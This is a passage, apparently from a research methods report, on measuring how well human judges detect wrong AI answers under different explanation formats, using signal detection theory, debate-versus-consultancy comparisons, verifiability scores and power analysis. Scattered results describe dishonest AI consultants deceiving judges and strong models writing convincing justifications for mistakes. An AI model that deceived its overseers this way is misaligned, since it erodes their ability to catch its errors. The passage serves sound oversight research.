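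This pattern is less convincing than it looks, because Fok and Weld classified the studies after their results were available, and some of the classifications are debatable. They counted the debate experiment by Parrish and colleagues as not allowing verification, even though judges had the passage. They counted the experiment by Bowman and colleagues as allowing it, but participants may have succeeded partly by deferring to the model when they didn't know the answer.

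The maze results fit the account well, as does Jakubik and colleagues' pilot study, in which 121 people decided whether to approve loans. When the AI's recommendation came with its predicted profit or loss for each choice, which people had no way to check, they followed the recommendation more often, especially when it was wrong.

Other results suggest that being able to verify an answer isn't enough. The written directions through the maze contained the same path as the highlighted version, but following them took so much effort that they didn't help. Fok and Weld allow for this by treating verification as a matter of degree and effort. The meal experiment is harder for their account to explain. The explanation listed the ingredients that the AI had recognised, and when the AI was wrong, the ingredient highest in carbohydrates was missing from the list. People could have compared the list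 with the photograph, but only 8% chose the right ingredient when they saw the suggestion immediately. Designs that encouraged thinking raised this to 27%, so some people could find the mistake but had not looked for it.

The book reviews in Bansal and colleagues' study don't fit well either. Highlighted words helped people there when the AI was wrong, even though the highlights couldn't prove whether a review was positive.

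An explanation can also reveal a mistake without showing whether the answer is wrong. As Fok and Weld point out, a path that crosses a wall doesn't prove the maze has no solution. Someone who spots a flaw in an argument may therefore reject a correct answer, as may have happened with Kirchner and colleagues' mathematics solutions. Kim and colleagues couldn't measure this effect because none of their explanations for correct answers contained a contradiction. Experiments should include some correct answers with flawed explanations. Otherwise, a format that exposes flaws will look safer than it is.

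Fok and Weld also make a prediction that researchers could test. Suppose a maze has three exits and the task is to find the one with the shortest route. They expect that showing a path to the AI's chosen exit won't help much, because people can't tell whether another exit is closer. Showing the shortest path to each exit should help.

The same approach would work for output formats. In a pilot, the experimenter can tell people to check every explanation, pay them for each mistake they find, and record how long they take. A second group then judges the same answers without being told to check. If the pilot group finds the mistakes but the second group accepts the wrong answers, people can check answers in that format but don't. If the pilot group also misses the mistakes, higher pay and reminders to think are unlikely to help, and the format needs to change.

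## Scoring false acceptance and false rejection

If judges accept fewer wrong answers with one format but also reject more correct ones, they may be no better at telling the two apart, just less willing to accept any answer. Signal detection theory uses the two error rates to calculate separate measures of how well judges tell correct answers from wrong ones, called sensitivity (d′), and how readily they accept answers, called the criterion (c).

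### How signal detection theory works

The theory assumes that the judge's overall impression of how correct an answer looks can be represented as a number. Correct answers tend to look better than wrong ones, but the two groups overlap. The judge sets a threshold and accepts every answer above it.

In the standard version, impressions of wrong answers follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Impressions of correct answers follow a bell curve of the same width with a mean of d′, so a larger d′ means less overlap. *The interpretation of behavior-model correlations in unidentified cognitive models* explains that setting the standard deviation to 1 is an arbitrary choice, so d′ is the number of standard deviations between the two means.

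Let H be the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, F the false acceptance rate, and k the threshold. The function z turns a proportion into a position on the bell curve. For example, half of the curve lies below its mean, so z(0.5) = 0, and about 84% lies below one standard deviation above the mean, so z(0.84) is about 1. The model then gives z(F) = −k and z(H) = d′ − k. Subtracting one from the other removes the threshold:

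d′ = z(H) − z(F).

A neutral threshold lies halfway between the two means, at d′/2. The criterion is the distance between the judge's threshold and that point:

c = k − d′/2 = −½[z(H) + z(F)].

When c is 0, the false acceptance and false rejection rates are equal. The judge leans towards accepting when c is negative and towards rejecting when it is positive. A judge with a c of 0 is right about 69% of the time when d′ is 1, 84% when it is 2 and 93% when it is 3.

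A judge might accept 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones with one format, but 70% and 10% with another. Sensitivity (d′) is 1.81 with both formats, while the criterion (c) is −0.38 with the first and +0.38 with the second. The judge distinguishes correct answers from wrong ones equally well with both formats, but is stricter with the second.

Readers need to check which convention a paper uses. Some researchers treat the error as the signal, which reverses the sign of c, and some leave out the minus sign in the formula.

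The low-prevalence effect is mostly a change in criterion. In *You shall not pass*, people checking identity documents were more willing to accept them when fakes were rare, but their sensitivity (d′) did not change detectably (p = 0.83).

### When d′ can mislead

If the two bell curves have different widths, d′ changes with the threshold. Wrong answers could easily vary more than correct ones, because some are absurd and others look perfect. Suppose judges' impressions of wrong answers have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.5, while their impressions of correct answers have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1. A judge with a threshold of 2 accepts 50% of correct answers and 9% of wrong ones, which gives a d′ of 1.33. If the same judge lowers the threshold to 0, they accept 98% and 50%, which gives a d′ of 2.0. A format that only made judges more willing to accept answers would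 therefore appear to improve their ability to tell correct answers from wrong ones.

Averaging acceptance rates across judges before calculating d′ can understate how well they distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. Suppose two judges each have a d′ of about 2. The lenient judge accepts 98% of correct answers and 50% of wrong ones, while the strict judge accepts 50% of correct answers and 2% of wrong ones. Their average rates are 74% and 26%, which give a d′ of only about 1.3. It is better to calculate d′ for each judge and then average, as long as each has judged enough answers.

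With few answers per judge, some will accept every correct answer or reject every wrong one, and z is infinite for a rate of 0 or 1. There are two common fixes:

- The log-linear rule adds 0.5 to the number of acceptances and 1 to the number of answers, separately for correct and wrong answers. *Rhythmic Modulation of Visual Perception by Continuous Rhythmic Auditory Stimulation* uses this rule.
- The other fix changes only the extreme rates. For N answers, it replaces 0 with 1/(2N) and 1 with 1 − 1/(2N), as in *A dual role of prestimulus spontaneous neural activity in visual object recognition*.

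Either fix makes d′ depend on the number of answers. If a judge accepts all ten correct answers and three of ten wrong ones, the log-linear rule gives H = 10.5/11 and F = 3.5/11, so d′ is 2.16. A judge who accepts all 100 correct answers and 30 of 100 wrong ones has the same raw rates but a d′ of 3.10. Each judge should therefore see the same numbers of correct and wrong answers in every format, and the experimenter should apply the same fix to every judge.

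### Using confidence ratings to draw a full curve

A single pair of error rates shows how a judge performs at one threshold. Confidence ratings show what would happen at others. Suppose judges see 100 correct and 100 wrong answers and say how sure they are of each verdict:

| Verdict | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Accept, sure | 50 | 10 |
| Accept, unsure | 30 | 20 |
| Reject, unsure | 15 | 30 |
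| Reject, sure | 5 | 40 |

Counting only the sure acceptances gives H = 50% and F = 10%. Counting all acceptances gives 80% and 30%, and counting everything except the sure rejections gives 95% and 60%. Plotting H against F at each threshold and joining the points produces a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve.

The area under this curve, which is the AUC that Steyvers and colleagues used, is about 0.81 when the points are joined by straight lines. The curve can also be used to check the assumption that the bell curves are equally wide. The three thresholds give d′ values of 1.28, 1.37 and 1.39, which are close enough to make the assumption reasonable. If d′ had risen or fallen steadily, the AUC would be a safer measure because it doesn't assume equal widths.

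Confidence can also show how accurate judges would be if they passed doubtful cases to someone else. Khan and colleagues tested this on debates in which the judge asked no questions. Discarding verdicts with less than 75% confidence left 65% of the test questions, and judges were right on 94% of those. Accuracy was higher with debate than with consultancy at every cut-off. High confidence was less reliable in the experiment by Michael and colleagues, where judges who were at least 95% confident after a debate between people were right only 88% of the time.

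### Three formats with similar accuracy

An experiment by Irons and colleagues shows how much average accuracy can leave out. They recruited 162 people through Prolific and asked each to judge 15 answers about three news articles on threatened animals. The answers covered details such as where a study took place and what it found, and on average 30% of them were wrong. One group of 54 had the full article, a second saw three paragraphs that a keyword search selected for each answer, and a third saw an AI-written explanation.

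Average accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.08), but the share of answers they accepted did (p < 0.001). These two figures are enough to estimate both error rates. If A is the share of answers accepted and P is accuracy, then with 30% wrong answers

A = 0.7H + 0.3F and P = 0.7H + 0.3(1 − F).

Solving these gives H = (A + P − 0.3)/1.4 and F = (A − P + 0.3)/0.6. For the AI explanation, F = (0.865 − 0.808 + 0.3)/0.6, or about 60%.

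| | Full document | Retrieved passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (reported) | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted (reported) | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| False acceptance rate (derived) | 26% | 19% | 60% |
| False rejection rate (derived) | 9% | 16% | 2% |
| d′ (derived) | 1.97 | 1.87 | 1.83 |
| c (derived) | −0.35 | −0.07 | −1.15 |

The explanation mainly made people more willing to accept. Sensitivity was almost the same in all three groups, but the criterion was far lower in the explanation group. If that group had kept its d′ of 1.83 but used the full-document group's criterion, its false acceptance rate would have been about 29% instead of 60%, and its false rejection rate about 10% instead of 2%.

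The instructions may have encouraged this leniency by giving participants reason to treat the explanation as an independent check. The researchers told participants that "a different AI will check the answer" and explain whether it was correct, but had asked the model to justify each answer. Participants' mean trust in the AI that produced the answers was 5.4 out of 7 with the explanations, compared with 4.1 with the full document and 4.3 with the passages.

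The paper's own analysis of wrong answers supports the derived rates. It plots each group's accuracy and reports that the explanation group did significantly worse than the other two, by 1.18 standard deviations compared with the full-document group and 1.78 compared with the passage group. The derived differences are 33 and 40 percentage points, which would imply standard deviations of about 28 and 23 points between people. Those are plausible, because a person's accuracy on only four or five wrong answers would vary by around 20 points through chance alone.

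The derived values of d′ are less certain than the error rates. They come from group averages, so they are too low if people within a group had different thresholds. The value for the explanation group is also very sensitive to the exact share of wrong answers, because that group accepted nearly every correct answer. If 28% of the answers they saw had been wrong, d′ would be 1.59, and if 32% had been wrong, it would be 2.34, while the false acceptance rate would stay close to 60% in both cases.

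Irons and colleagues compared each group's acceptance rate with 70%, the share of answers that were correct. The full-document group came close, at 71.5%, but only because it wrongly accepted about 8% of all answers and wrongly rejected about 6%, so the errors nearly cancelled. Someone who accepted 70% of answers at random would do even better on this comparison.

For short answers, such as a location, accuracy was similar in all three groups. For lists and summaries, the explanation group was significantly less accurate than the full-document group and accepted far more answers, while the passage group accepted the fewest. Irons and colleagues suggest that people may have rejected answers when the passages didn't contain enough information to check them. The researchers hadn't planned to compare answer types.

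### Why choosing between two answers is easier

In consultancy, the judge has to decide whether one argument is good enough to accept, while in debate the judge only has to decide which of two arguments is better. A judge who finds every argument convincing would accept every answer in consultancy, but could still pick the more convincing side of a debate. Two arguments also give the judge two chances to notice a difference.

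Signal detection theory predicts how much this should help. Suppose the judge forms independent impressions of a correct and a wrong answer and picks the one that looks better. The difference between the impressions has a mean of d′ and a standard deviation of √2. If Φ(x) is the share of the bell curve below x, the judge is right with probability Φ(d′/√2). A neutral judge of a single argument is right with probability Φ(d′/2). At equal d′, therefore,

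accuracy with two arguments = Φ(√2 × z(accuracy with one argument)).

For consultancy accuracy of 74%, z is 0.643. Multiplying by √2 gives 0.910, which corresponds to 82%.

| Experiment | Accuracy in consultancy | Predicted with two independent arguments | Observed in debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human advocates | 74% | 82% | 84% |
| Khan and colleagues, human judges | 78% | 86% | 88% |
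| Arnesen and colleagues, model judge | 68% | 75% | 77% |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 advocates | 80% | 88% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues, model judge | 54% | 56% | 76% |

In the first three rows, most of debate's advantage seems to have come from having two arguments to compare. The advantage was about ten points in each experiment, and the prediction, which leaves out replies between the debaters, accounts for seven or eight of them. In Arnesen and colleagues' double consultancy, which had two arguments but no replies, accuracy was 75%, exactly as predicted.

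The close match is partly luck, because the samples of human debates and consultancies were small. The two-point gap between predicted and observed accuracy in the first row has a 95% margin of error of about 12 points, so the replies could have helped a great deal or done some harm.

The prediction also depends on several idealisations:

- The judge has no lean towards accepting or rejecting in consultancy, and no preference for either side in debate.
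- The two impressions are independent, and their bell curves have the same width.
- An argument is as informative in a debate as in a consultancy. In these experiments, each debater could write only half as much per round as a consultant.
- The judges and questions are equivalent in the two conditions.

In the last row of the table, the judge is a model with a strong tendency to accept answers. In consultancy, it accepts 98% of correct answers and 90% of wrong ones. Its accuracy is only 54%, but its d′ is 0.77, which predicts 71% accuracy with two arguments. An unbiased judge with the same 54% accuracy would be predicted to reach only 56%. Low accuracy in consultancy can therefore come from a tendency to accept answers that matters much less when the judge has to choose between two.

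Michael and colleagues' figures allow a more careful prediction for human advocates. Dishonest consultants deceived judges 40% of the time, so F is 0.40. If half of the consultants were honest, the judges' overall accuracy of 74% with consultants implies that H is about 0.88. These rates give a d′ of 1.43 and a predicted debate accuracy of 84%, which matches the accuracy observed in debate.

With GPT-4 as the advocate, the same calculation predicts 89%, but judges reached only 78%. One possible reason is that, as Michael and colleagues suggest, judges who caught an AI consultant in a badly told lie could tell its answer was wrong. Such lies may have been easier to catch in a long conversation with one advocate. The samples were also small enough that chance could explain much of the gap.

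### A metric that balances easy and hard answers

Zhu and colleagues propose a single score for how well a justification helps a judge, which they call balanced verifiability. A rater first judges each answer without the justification. The same or another rater then judges it with the justification. The first verdicts divide the answers into four groups, and the score is the average accuracy of the second verdicts across those groups:

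v = ¼(v₁ + v₂ + v₃ + v₄).

Here v₁ is accuracy on wrong answers that the first rater accepted, and v₂ is accuracy on wrong answers that the first rater rejected. The other two are accuracy on correct answers, v₃ for those the first rater rejected and v₄ for those the first rater accepted. A rater who accepts every answer scores 0, 0, 1 and 1, which averages 0.5 no matter how rare wrong answers are.

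Zhu and colleagues used three small AI models to rate the justifications of seven other models on five sets of questions. The more accurate models tended to score lower. The table shows four of the seven models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Model | Accuracy of its answers | Balanced score | Wrong, first accepted | Wrong, first rejected | Correct, first rejected | Correct, first accepted |
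|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 75.4% | 0.760 | 0.469 | 0.723 | 0.886 | 0.962 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 77.9% | 0.804 | 0.595 | 0.764 | 0.893 | 0.963 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 95.9% | 0.569 | 0.073 | 0.263 | 0.950 | 0.991 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 97.2% | 0.640 | 0.223 | 0.429 | 0.916 | 0.991 |

The decline comes entirely from wrong answers. When DeepSeek-V3 was wrong and raters had initially rejected its answer, they still rejected it only 26% of the time after reading its justification. One exception to the pattern is Llama 4 Maverick, which had the highest score of the seven models (0.833) on competition-level mathematics even though 90.3% of its answers were correct.

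Stronger models may write more convincing justifications for their mistakes, but they may also make their mistakes on harder questions. Sorting answers by the first verdict controls for difficulty only roughly. A fairer comparison would use questions that both models got wrong, as Wen and colleagues did. Strong models also give few wrong answers, so a single verdict can change the score a lot. In a group of five answers, changing one verdict moves the overall score by 0.05.

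Zhu and colleagues also followed two models through training. The verifiability score rose by 0.05 to 0.13 between the start of post-training and the final version in all eight comparisons, although they conclude that verifiability stayed roughly flat while accuracy rose. Much of the gain came from correct answers that raters had first rejected. On GSM8K, the Tulu 3.1 model's scores on both groups of wrong answers fell, which is the change most important for safety.

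### Rewording and added information

Zhu and colleagues next rewrote justifications as numbered steps, in a more formal style or in simpler language, without changing the final answers. Each kind of rewrite lowered the score for all three models they tested on GSM8K, by up to 0.08. The effects on the competition problems were small and mixed.

Two other methods added information. One compared a solution with alternative solutions to the same problem and rewrote it to point out disagreements. This raised the score by 0.02 to 0.08 on mathematics but did not help consistently on factual questions. The other method, used for factual questions, had a stronger model check each claim, then rewrote the justification with a note beside every claim the model had marked as wrong or couldn't verify. This raised the score by 0.03 to 0.09.

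Making only the least confident justifications sound less certain hardly helped. The gain was usually below 0.02, and making every justification sound uncertain often worked at least as well.

These results suggest that new information helps raters more than new wording does, but many of the differences are small compared with the variation in the baseline. The paper gives three baseline scores for the final Tulu 3.1 model on GSM8K (0.839, 0.788 and 0.757), and that spread is about as large as the biggest effects of rewriting. The same 8-billion-parameter model also did most of the rewriting, so some of the harm from stylistic changes may have come from poor editing.

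### When the balanced score rises without any help from the justification

A score above 0.5 doesn't prove that a justification helped. Suppose the justification is blank, and the first rater must answer immediately while the second can reason first. If reasoning makes the second rater right 85% of the time in each of the four groups, the balanced score is 0.85.

Zhu and colleagues' main experiments avoid this problem by doing the reverse. The rater could write up to 256 tokens of reasoning when given only the answer, but had to respond immediately when given the justification. They chose this combination because it best matched the verdicts of their human participants. This setup may understate how much a justification would help a rater who had time to think about it.

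Two equally able raters who both ignore the justification can get different scores. A rater who repeats every first verdict scores 0, 1, 0 and 1, which averages 0.5. A rater who makes a fresh judgement, with an independent 80% chance of being right, scores 0.8. People are likely to fall between the two, because they don't always give the same verdict twice.

The remedy is a control in which the second rater judges the answers again without the justification. The experimenter calculates the balanced score for this control in the same way and subtracts it from the score with the justification. The control matters less when comparing two versions of the same justification, because the same raters judge the same groups of answers in both cases.

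### Weighting the two errors by cost

Neither d′ nor the balanced score shows which format is best for a particular use. That depends on how common wrong answers will be and how much each error costs. Let w be the expected share of wrong answers in use, Cₐ the cost of accepting a wrong answer and Cᵣ the cost of rejecting a correct one. Then

expected cost per answer = (1 − w) × false rejection rate × Cᵣ + w × false acceptance rate × Cₐ.

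The error rates derived from the experiment by Irons and colleagues can be used to compare the expected loss from each format, assuming that 10% of answers will be wrong in use. The AI explanation has the lowest expected loss if accepting a wrong answer is less than about twice as bad as rejecting a correct one. The full document is best when it is between about 2 and 8.6 times as bad, and the retrieved passages are best above that. Any of the three formats can therefore be the best choice, even though their accuracy in the experiment was similar.

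Checking time can change this ranking. Judges took an average of 45.8 seconds to reach a correct verdict with the full document, 33.0 with the passages and 25.4 with the explanation. Suppose that rejecting a correct answer wastes five minutes, and that the only other losses are the judge's time and the time wasted by accepting wrong answers. The total is lowest with the explanation if accepting a wrong answer wastes less than about 19 minutes, and lowest with the passages if it wastes more. It is never lowest with the full document, because the extra reading takes more time than the lower false rejection rate saves.

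These calculations assume that the error rates would be the same in use. Judges who know the costs may change their threshold. According to signal detection theory, the criterion with the lowest expected cost is

c = (1/d′) × ln[wCₐ / ((1 − w)Cᵣ)],

where ln is the natural logarithm. If both errors had been equally costly in the experiment, with 30% wrong answers, the best criterion would have been between −0.43 and −0.46 for the three groups. The full-document group was close to this at −0.35, the passage group was too strict at −0.07, and the explanation group was much too lenient at −1.15. But if only 10% of the answers had been wrong, the best criterion for the explanation group would have been −1.20, so its leniency would have been nearly ideal.

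A poor criterion may be easier to correct than low sensitivity. An experimenter can tell judges how serious each kind of error is, or pay them accordingly, and see whether they become stricter. If two formats have the same d′ but judges using one keep accepting too many wrong answers despite clear instructions, that is a good reason to prefer the other.

### What to print in a results table

A results table should let readers recalculate every score and apply their own costs. For each format, including the answer-only condition, it should give:

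- the number of correct answers judged and the number accepted;
- the number of wrong answers judged and the number accepted, separately for natural, planted and optimised errors;
- both error rates, d′ and c, with a note on whether d′ comes from individual judges or pooled rates and how the researchers handled rates of 0 and 1;
- the average time per verdict, including wrong verdicts;
- the number of abstentions and timeouts, and how the researchers counted them.

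Researchers should report the share of wrong answers, and what judges knew about that share, in the caption. If judges gave confidence ratings, researchers should also publish the number of correct and wrong answers at each confidence level so that readers can draw the curve.

Debate needs a separate column for accuracy, because a choice between two answers doesn't produce separate false acceptance and false rejection rates. To compare debate with consultancy, researchers can calculate d′ = √2 × z(accuracy). For the debates between human advocates in Michael and colleagues' experiment, the formula gives 1.41, almost the same as the 1.43 derived for consultancy, even though the two formats differed in accuracy by ten percentage points.

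## Assigning items to judges and deciding how many judgements to collect

The margin of error on an error rate depends on the number of judges, the number of answers and how the experimenter divides the answers among the judges. The experimenter first decides whether each judge works with one format or several.

### One format per judge or all of them

Zhou and colleagues gave each student a single format. Zhu and colleagues gave every student both of the formats they compared, and mixed the items so that practice and tiredness would affect both formats about equally.

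Giving each judge every format takes fewer people than giving each judge only one. Some judges accept almost anything, and if chance puts more of them in the debate group, debate will get a higher false acceptance rate. When every judge sees both formats, a lenient judge raises both rates and the difference between them hardly changes. To detect an effect of 0.4 standard deviations, which is typical in psychology, an experiment needs two groups of 99 people or a single group of 51 who experience both conditions, according to *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models* (Brysbaert and Stevens, 2018).

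The drawback is carry-over, in which one format changes how people judge the next. After reading several debates, someone may also ask what an opponent would say when they read a single explanation. Trust can carry over too. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), 240 people worked with an AI on three tasks. People who rated the AI ten points higher at the end of one task began the next with expectations three points higher, on average. The AI's accuracy on the earlier task had no detectable effect on those expectations.

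The usual remedy is counterbalancing, in which a random half of the judges start with one format and the rest start with the other. But *Causal Inference in Counterbalanced Within-Subjects Designs* (Ho and Min, 2025) shows that this works only if carry-over is the same in both directions. Suppose judges are right 70% of the time with plain text and 80% with a graph. Judges who start with the graph learn a way of checking that raises their later accuracy with plain text to 76%, but judges who start with plain text learn nothing that helps them with the graph. The graph's advantage is then ten points in the first half of the experiment and four in the second, so averaging the two halves gives an estimate of seven points instead of ten.

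The first half alone is equivalent to an experiment with one format per judge, so comparing the halves can reveal the problem. The experimenter can then use only the first half, but loses half of the data. A long break between formats, like the two weeks in the pathology experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, may also help.

Giving each judge only one format is safer if judges are plentiful or if one format might teach a habit that affects how they judge the others. If experts are scarce, each one may have to judge every format.

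Judges also learn and tire when they see only one format. *Improving Measurement by Accounting for Time-Varying Fluctuations* (Liang, 2025) describes how such changes during a session can bias measurements. Showing each judge the items in a different random order avoids the problem with Kirchner and colleagues' ordered pilot. If one format is more tiring than another, random order won't remove the difference, but plotting accuracy against position in the session will reveal it.

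### Rotating the items

Each judge should see each question only once, because they may remember it the second time. This applies even when a question has both a correct and a wrong answer to judge, since a judge who has seen one answer knows something about the other. Across the whole experiment, though, every question should appear in every format so that no format gets easier questions than another.

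Rotation achieves both. With two formats, two versions of each answer and 32 questions, the experimenter needs four lists:

| | Questions 1–8 | Questions 9–16 | Questions 17–24 | Questions 25–32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List 1 | Quotations, correct | Quotations, wrong | Reasoning, correct | Reasoning, wrong |
| List 2 | Quotations, wrong | Reasoning, correct | Reasoning, wrong | Quotations, correct |
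| List 3 | Reasoning, correct | Reasoning, wrong | Quotations, correct | Quotations, wrong |
| List 4 | Reasoning, wrong | Quotations, correct | Quotations, wrong | Reasoning, correct |

The experimenter randomly assigns equal numbers of judges to each list. If each judge uses only one format, two lists are enough. One has correct answers to questions 1–16 and wrong answers to the rest, and the other has the reverse. Both format groups use both lists.

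### Judges and items are both samples

A hundred verdicts from ten people contain less information than a hundred verdicts from a hundred people, because each person's verdicts resemble one another. Swaroop and colleagues found that people who relied too much on the AI in the first half of the study tended to do so again in the second half.

Ignoring these similarities can produce false findings. *Who and What?* (2026) reproduced an earlier analysis of ratings in the POPQUORN dataset. Every significant effect disappeared once the statistical model allowed for differences between raters.

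Adding items can't make up for having too few judges. In *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026), three people rated emojis that language models had produced for a set of sentences. For two of the three raters, leaving out that person's ratings changed which model came top. The paper calculates that it would take 27 raters to reach the usual standard of reliability with the existing 290 items, and that three raters could not reach it with any number of sentences.

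Judgements of the same item resemble one another too. Suppose an experiment has five wrong answers, and quotations happen to expose one of them, reducing its acceptance rate from 60% to 10%, but make no difference to the other four. The average false acceptance rate falls by ten points. With a thousand more judges, the experiment would measure that drop very precisely, but the drop would still come from a single answer.

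The experimenter therefore has to treat both the items and the judges as samples. The items don't have to be chosen at random. According to *Choosing the correlation structure of mixed effect models for experiments with stimuli* (2019), it is enough that the researcher could have chosen others. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017), in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, show that when the number of items is fixed, adding participants often raises the chance of detecting a real effect only up to a limit, which can be well below 100%. In *Assessing effect sizes, variability, and power in the on-line study of language* (2024), an experiment with 20 items had less than a 60% chance of detecting the effect, even with 96 participants.

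Questions about the same text also form a cluster. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calculated the uncertainty of a model's score on DROP, a reading comprehension test with many questions per passage. The standard error was 0.44 points when he treated the questions as independent and 1.34 points when he allowed for the shared passages. In an experiment with ten questions about each of four stories, treating the 40 questions as independent would similarly understate the uncertainty.

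### A model that allows for both

A mixed-effects model estimates the average effect of a format while allowing judges and items to differ. The data have one row per judgement, and the model predicts whether the judge accepts the answer:

z(probability of accepting) = β₀ + β₁F + β₂C + β₃FC + J + I.

Here z is the same function as in the formula for d′. F is −½ for the old format and +½ for the new one, and C is −½ for a wrong answer and +½ for a correct one. J is how far the judge departs from the average, and I is how far the item does. The model assumes that both vary around zero and estimates how widely.

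With this coding, the coefficients correspond to measures from signal detection theory. β₂ is the average d′ across the two formats. β₃, the interaction between format and correctness, is the amount by which the new format raises d′. β₁ is the fall in the criterion, c, and shows whether the new format makes judges more willing to accept any answer. A format that only made judges more trusting would have a positive β₁ and a β₃ of zero. These values describe a typical judge and a typical item.

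The judge term, J, includes how lenient each judge is and how well they distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. If judges see both formats, J should also include how much the format affects each judge. The item term, I, should likewise let the format's effect vary from item to item. Judd and colleagues generally recommend including every such term that can be estimated from the design, and dropping the more complicated interactions only if the software can't fit the model.

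Some researchers instead analyze the judges' averages and the items' averages separately, and accept a result if both analyses are significant. According to *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, this approach does not keep the false positive rate at its stated level.

### How many judgements to collect

Suppose an experimenter wants to detect a difference between false acceptance rates of 30% and 40%. They want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a significant result if the difference is real, and test at the 5% level. For independent judgements, Miller's sample-size formula reduces to

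n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

With p₁ = 0.3 and p₂ = 0.4, this gives 7.85 × (0.21 + 0.24) / 0.01, or about 353 judgements of wrong answers per format.

But one person's judgements aren't independent. If each judge sees m wrong answers, and the correlation between two of their verdicts is ρ, the experimenter must multiply n by

1 + (m − 1)ρ.

With ten wrong answers per judge and a correlation of 0.1, the multiplier is 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9. The experiment then needs about 671 judgements of wrong answers, or 68 judges, per format. If 30% of the items are wrong, each judge has to check about 33 items to see ten wrong ones, which takes about 25 minutes at 45 seconds per item. Comparing two formats with separate groups takes 136 judges and almost 4,500 judgements.

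| Wrong answers per judge | Multiplier | Judgements of wrong answers per format | Judges per format | Items per judge if 30% are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.4 | 494 | 99 | 17 |
| 10 | 1.9 | 671 | 68 | 33 |
| 20 | 2.9 | 1,024 | 52 | 67 |
| 40 | 4.9 | 1,731 | 44 | 133 |

Beyond a certain point, longer sessions barely reduce the number of judges needed. With a correlation of 0.1, each format needs at least 36 judges, however long the sessions are. Detecting a smaller difference, such as 30% against 35%, takes almost four times as many judgements. The same calculation applies to false rejections, so the one correct solution shown to each student in Zhou and colleagues' study was too few.

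If every judge instead sees five wrong answers in each format, their leniency largely cancels out, and about 64 judges are enough for the whole experiment. This assumes that there is no carry-over and that the format helps every judge equally.

These figures don't allow for differences between items. Suppose the ten-point benefit is an average, and that it varies across wrong answers with a standard deviation of 15 points. 80% power requires a standard error of at most 10/2.8, or about 3.6 points. If all the judges see the same ten wrong answers, the choice of answers alone contributes 15/√10, or 4.7 points, to the standard error, so no number of judges would be enough. If each judge instead gets a random ten from a pool of 40 wrong answers, the experiment needs roughly 121 judges per format. With a pool of 100, it needs about 82.

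A large pool of items reduces the number of judges needed without making anyone's session longer. Zhou and colleagues drew each student's items from a pool of 500 solutions, while Zhu and colleagues used 40 problems.

The experimenter has to estimate the correlation and the variation between items from a pilot or an earlier study. They can then simulate the experiment many times, fit the mixed-effects model to each set of simulated verdicts, and count how often it detects the difference. Brysbaert and Stevens favour simulation because it works for any design, and found that a standard formula was too optimistic for one large dataset. Their recommendation of 1,600 observations per condition is for reaction times and doesn't apply to accept or reject verdicts. For numerical outcomes such as checking time, *Precise Asymptotics for Linear Mixed Models with Crossed Random Effects* (2024) gives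 a formula. Simulated experiments that used it to aim for 90% power achieved between 87.8% and 90.2%.

Running a model judge again on the same items only averages out the randomness in its answers; it doesn't add another judge. In Miller's example with 198 questions, going from one run to ten reduced the smallest detectable difference between two models from 13.2 to 7.5 percentage points. Analysing the difference on each question also helps, because the same questions tend to be hard in both conditions. *evalci* (2026), a software package for comparing model evaluations, does these paired and clustered calculations.

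### Testing whether two formats are equivalent

Researchers often want to show that a cheaper or quicker format is as good as the existing one. A non-significant difference doesn't show this, because a small experiment can easily miss a large difference. Halsey (2025) explains in *Saying 'no' with confidence* that an ordinary p-value can provide evidence against the claim that there is no difference, but never for it.

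Zhou and colleagues found no significant differences in accuracy between their three interactive formats, but students were right 80.6% of the time with interactive text and 85.6% with the graph. If all the judgements were independent, the 90% confidence interval for the graph's advantage would run from about zero to ten percentage points, and the correct interval is probably wider. The graph could still be considerably better.

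An equivalence test checks whether the data rule out any difference large enough to matter. The experimenter first sets bounds, such as ten points in either direction, then tests whether the true difference could be above the upper bound or below the lower one. If the test rejects both possibilities at the 5% level, the experimenter concludes that the formats are equivalent within those bounds. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results*, note that this is the same as checking whether the whole 90% confidence interval lies within the bounds.

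Suppose an experiment with 68 judges per format finds false acceptance rates of 30% and 33%. The 90% interval for the difference runs from about −2.7 to 8.7 points. The difference isn't significant, and the formats are equivalent within bounds of ten points, but the result is inconclusive with bounds of five.

The bounds should come from the decision the experiment will inform. Suppose judges take 20 seconds longer per answer with a new format, 10% of answers are wrong, and accepting a wrong one wastes an hour. Lowering the false acceptance rate by one percentage point saves 0.1 × 0.01 × 3,600 = 3.6 seconds per answer. The new format is worth the extra time only if it lowers the rate by more than about 5.6 points, so that is a reasonable bound. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) recommends setting the bounds before collecting data, because someone who has seen the results can choose bounds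 wide enough to contain them.

If both formats really have a false acceptance rate of 30%, an experiment needs about 360 independent judgements per format, or 69 judges under the earlier assumptions, to have 80% power to show that the rates are equivalent within ten points. Showing equivalence within five points takes four times as many judgements. The experimenter should test both error rates for equivalence, because two formats can have similar accuracy even if one leads to more false acceptances and the other to more false rejections.

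### What to fix in advance

Preregistration means publishing a dated plan for the experiment before collecting the data. It stops researchers from choosing, even unintentionally, the analysis that makes their preferred format look best. For a checkability experiment, the plan should settle at least the following:

- Exclusions. Zhou and colleagues plotted how long students took before excluding those who averaged under 20 or over 400 seconds per question. They removed only four people, so this probably changed little, but someone who has seen the data can pick a cut-off that favours one format.
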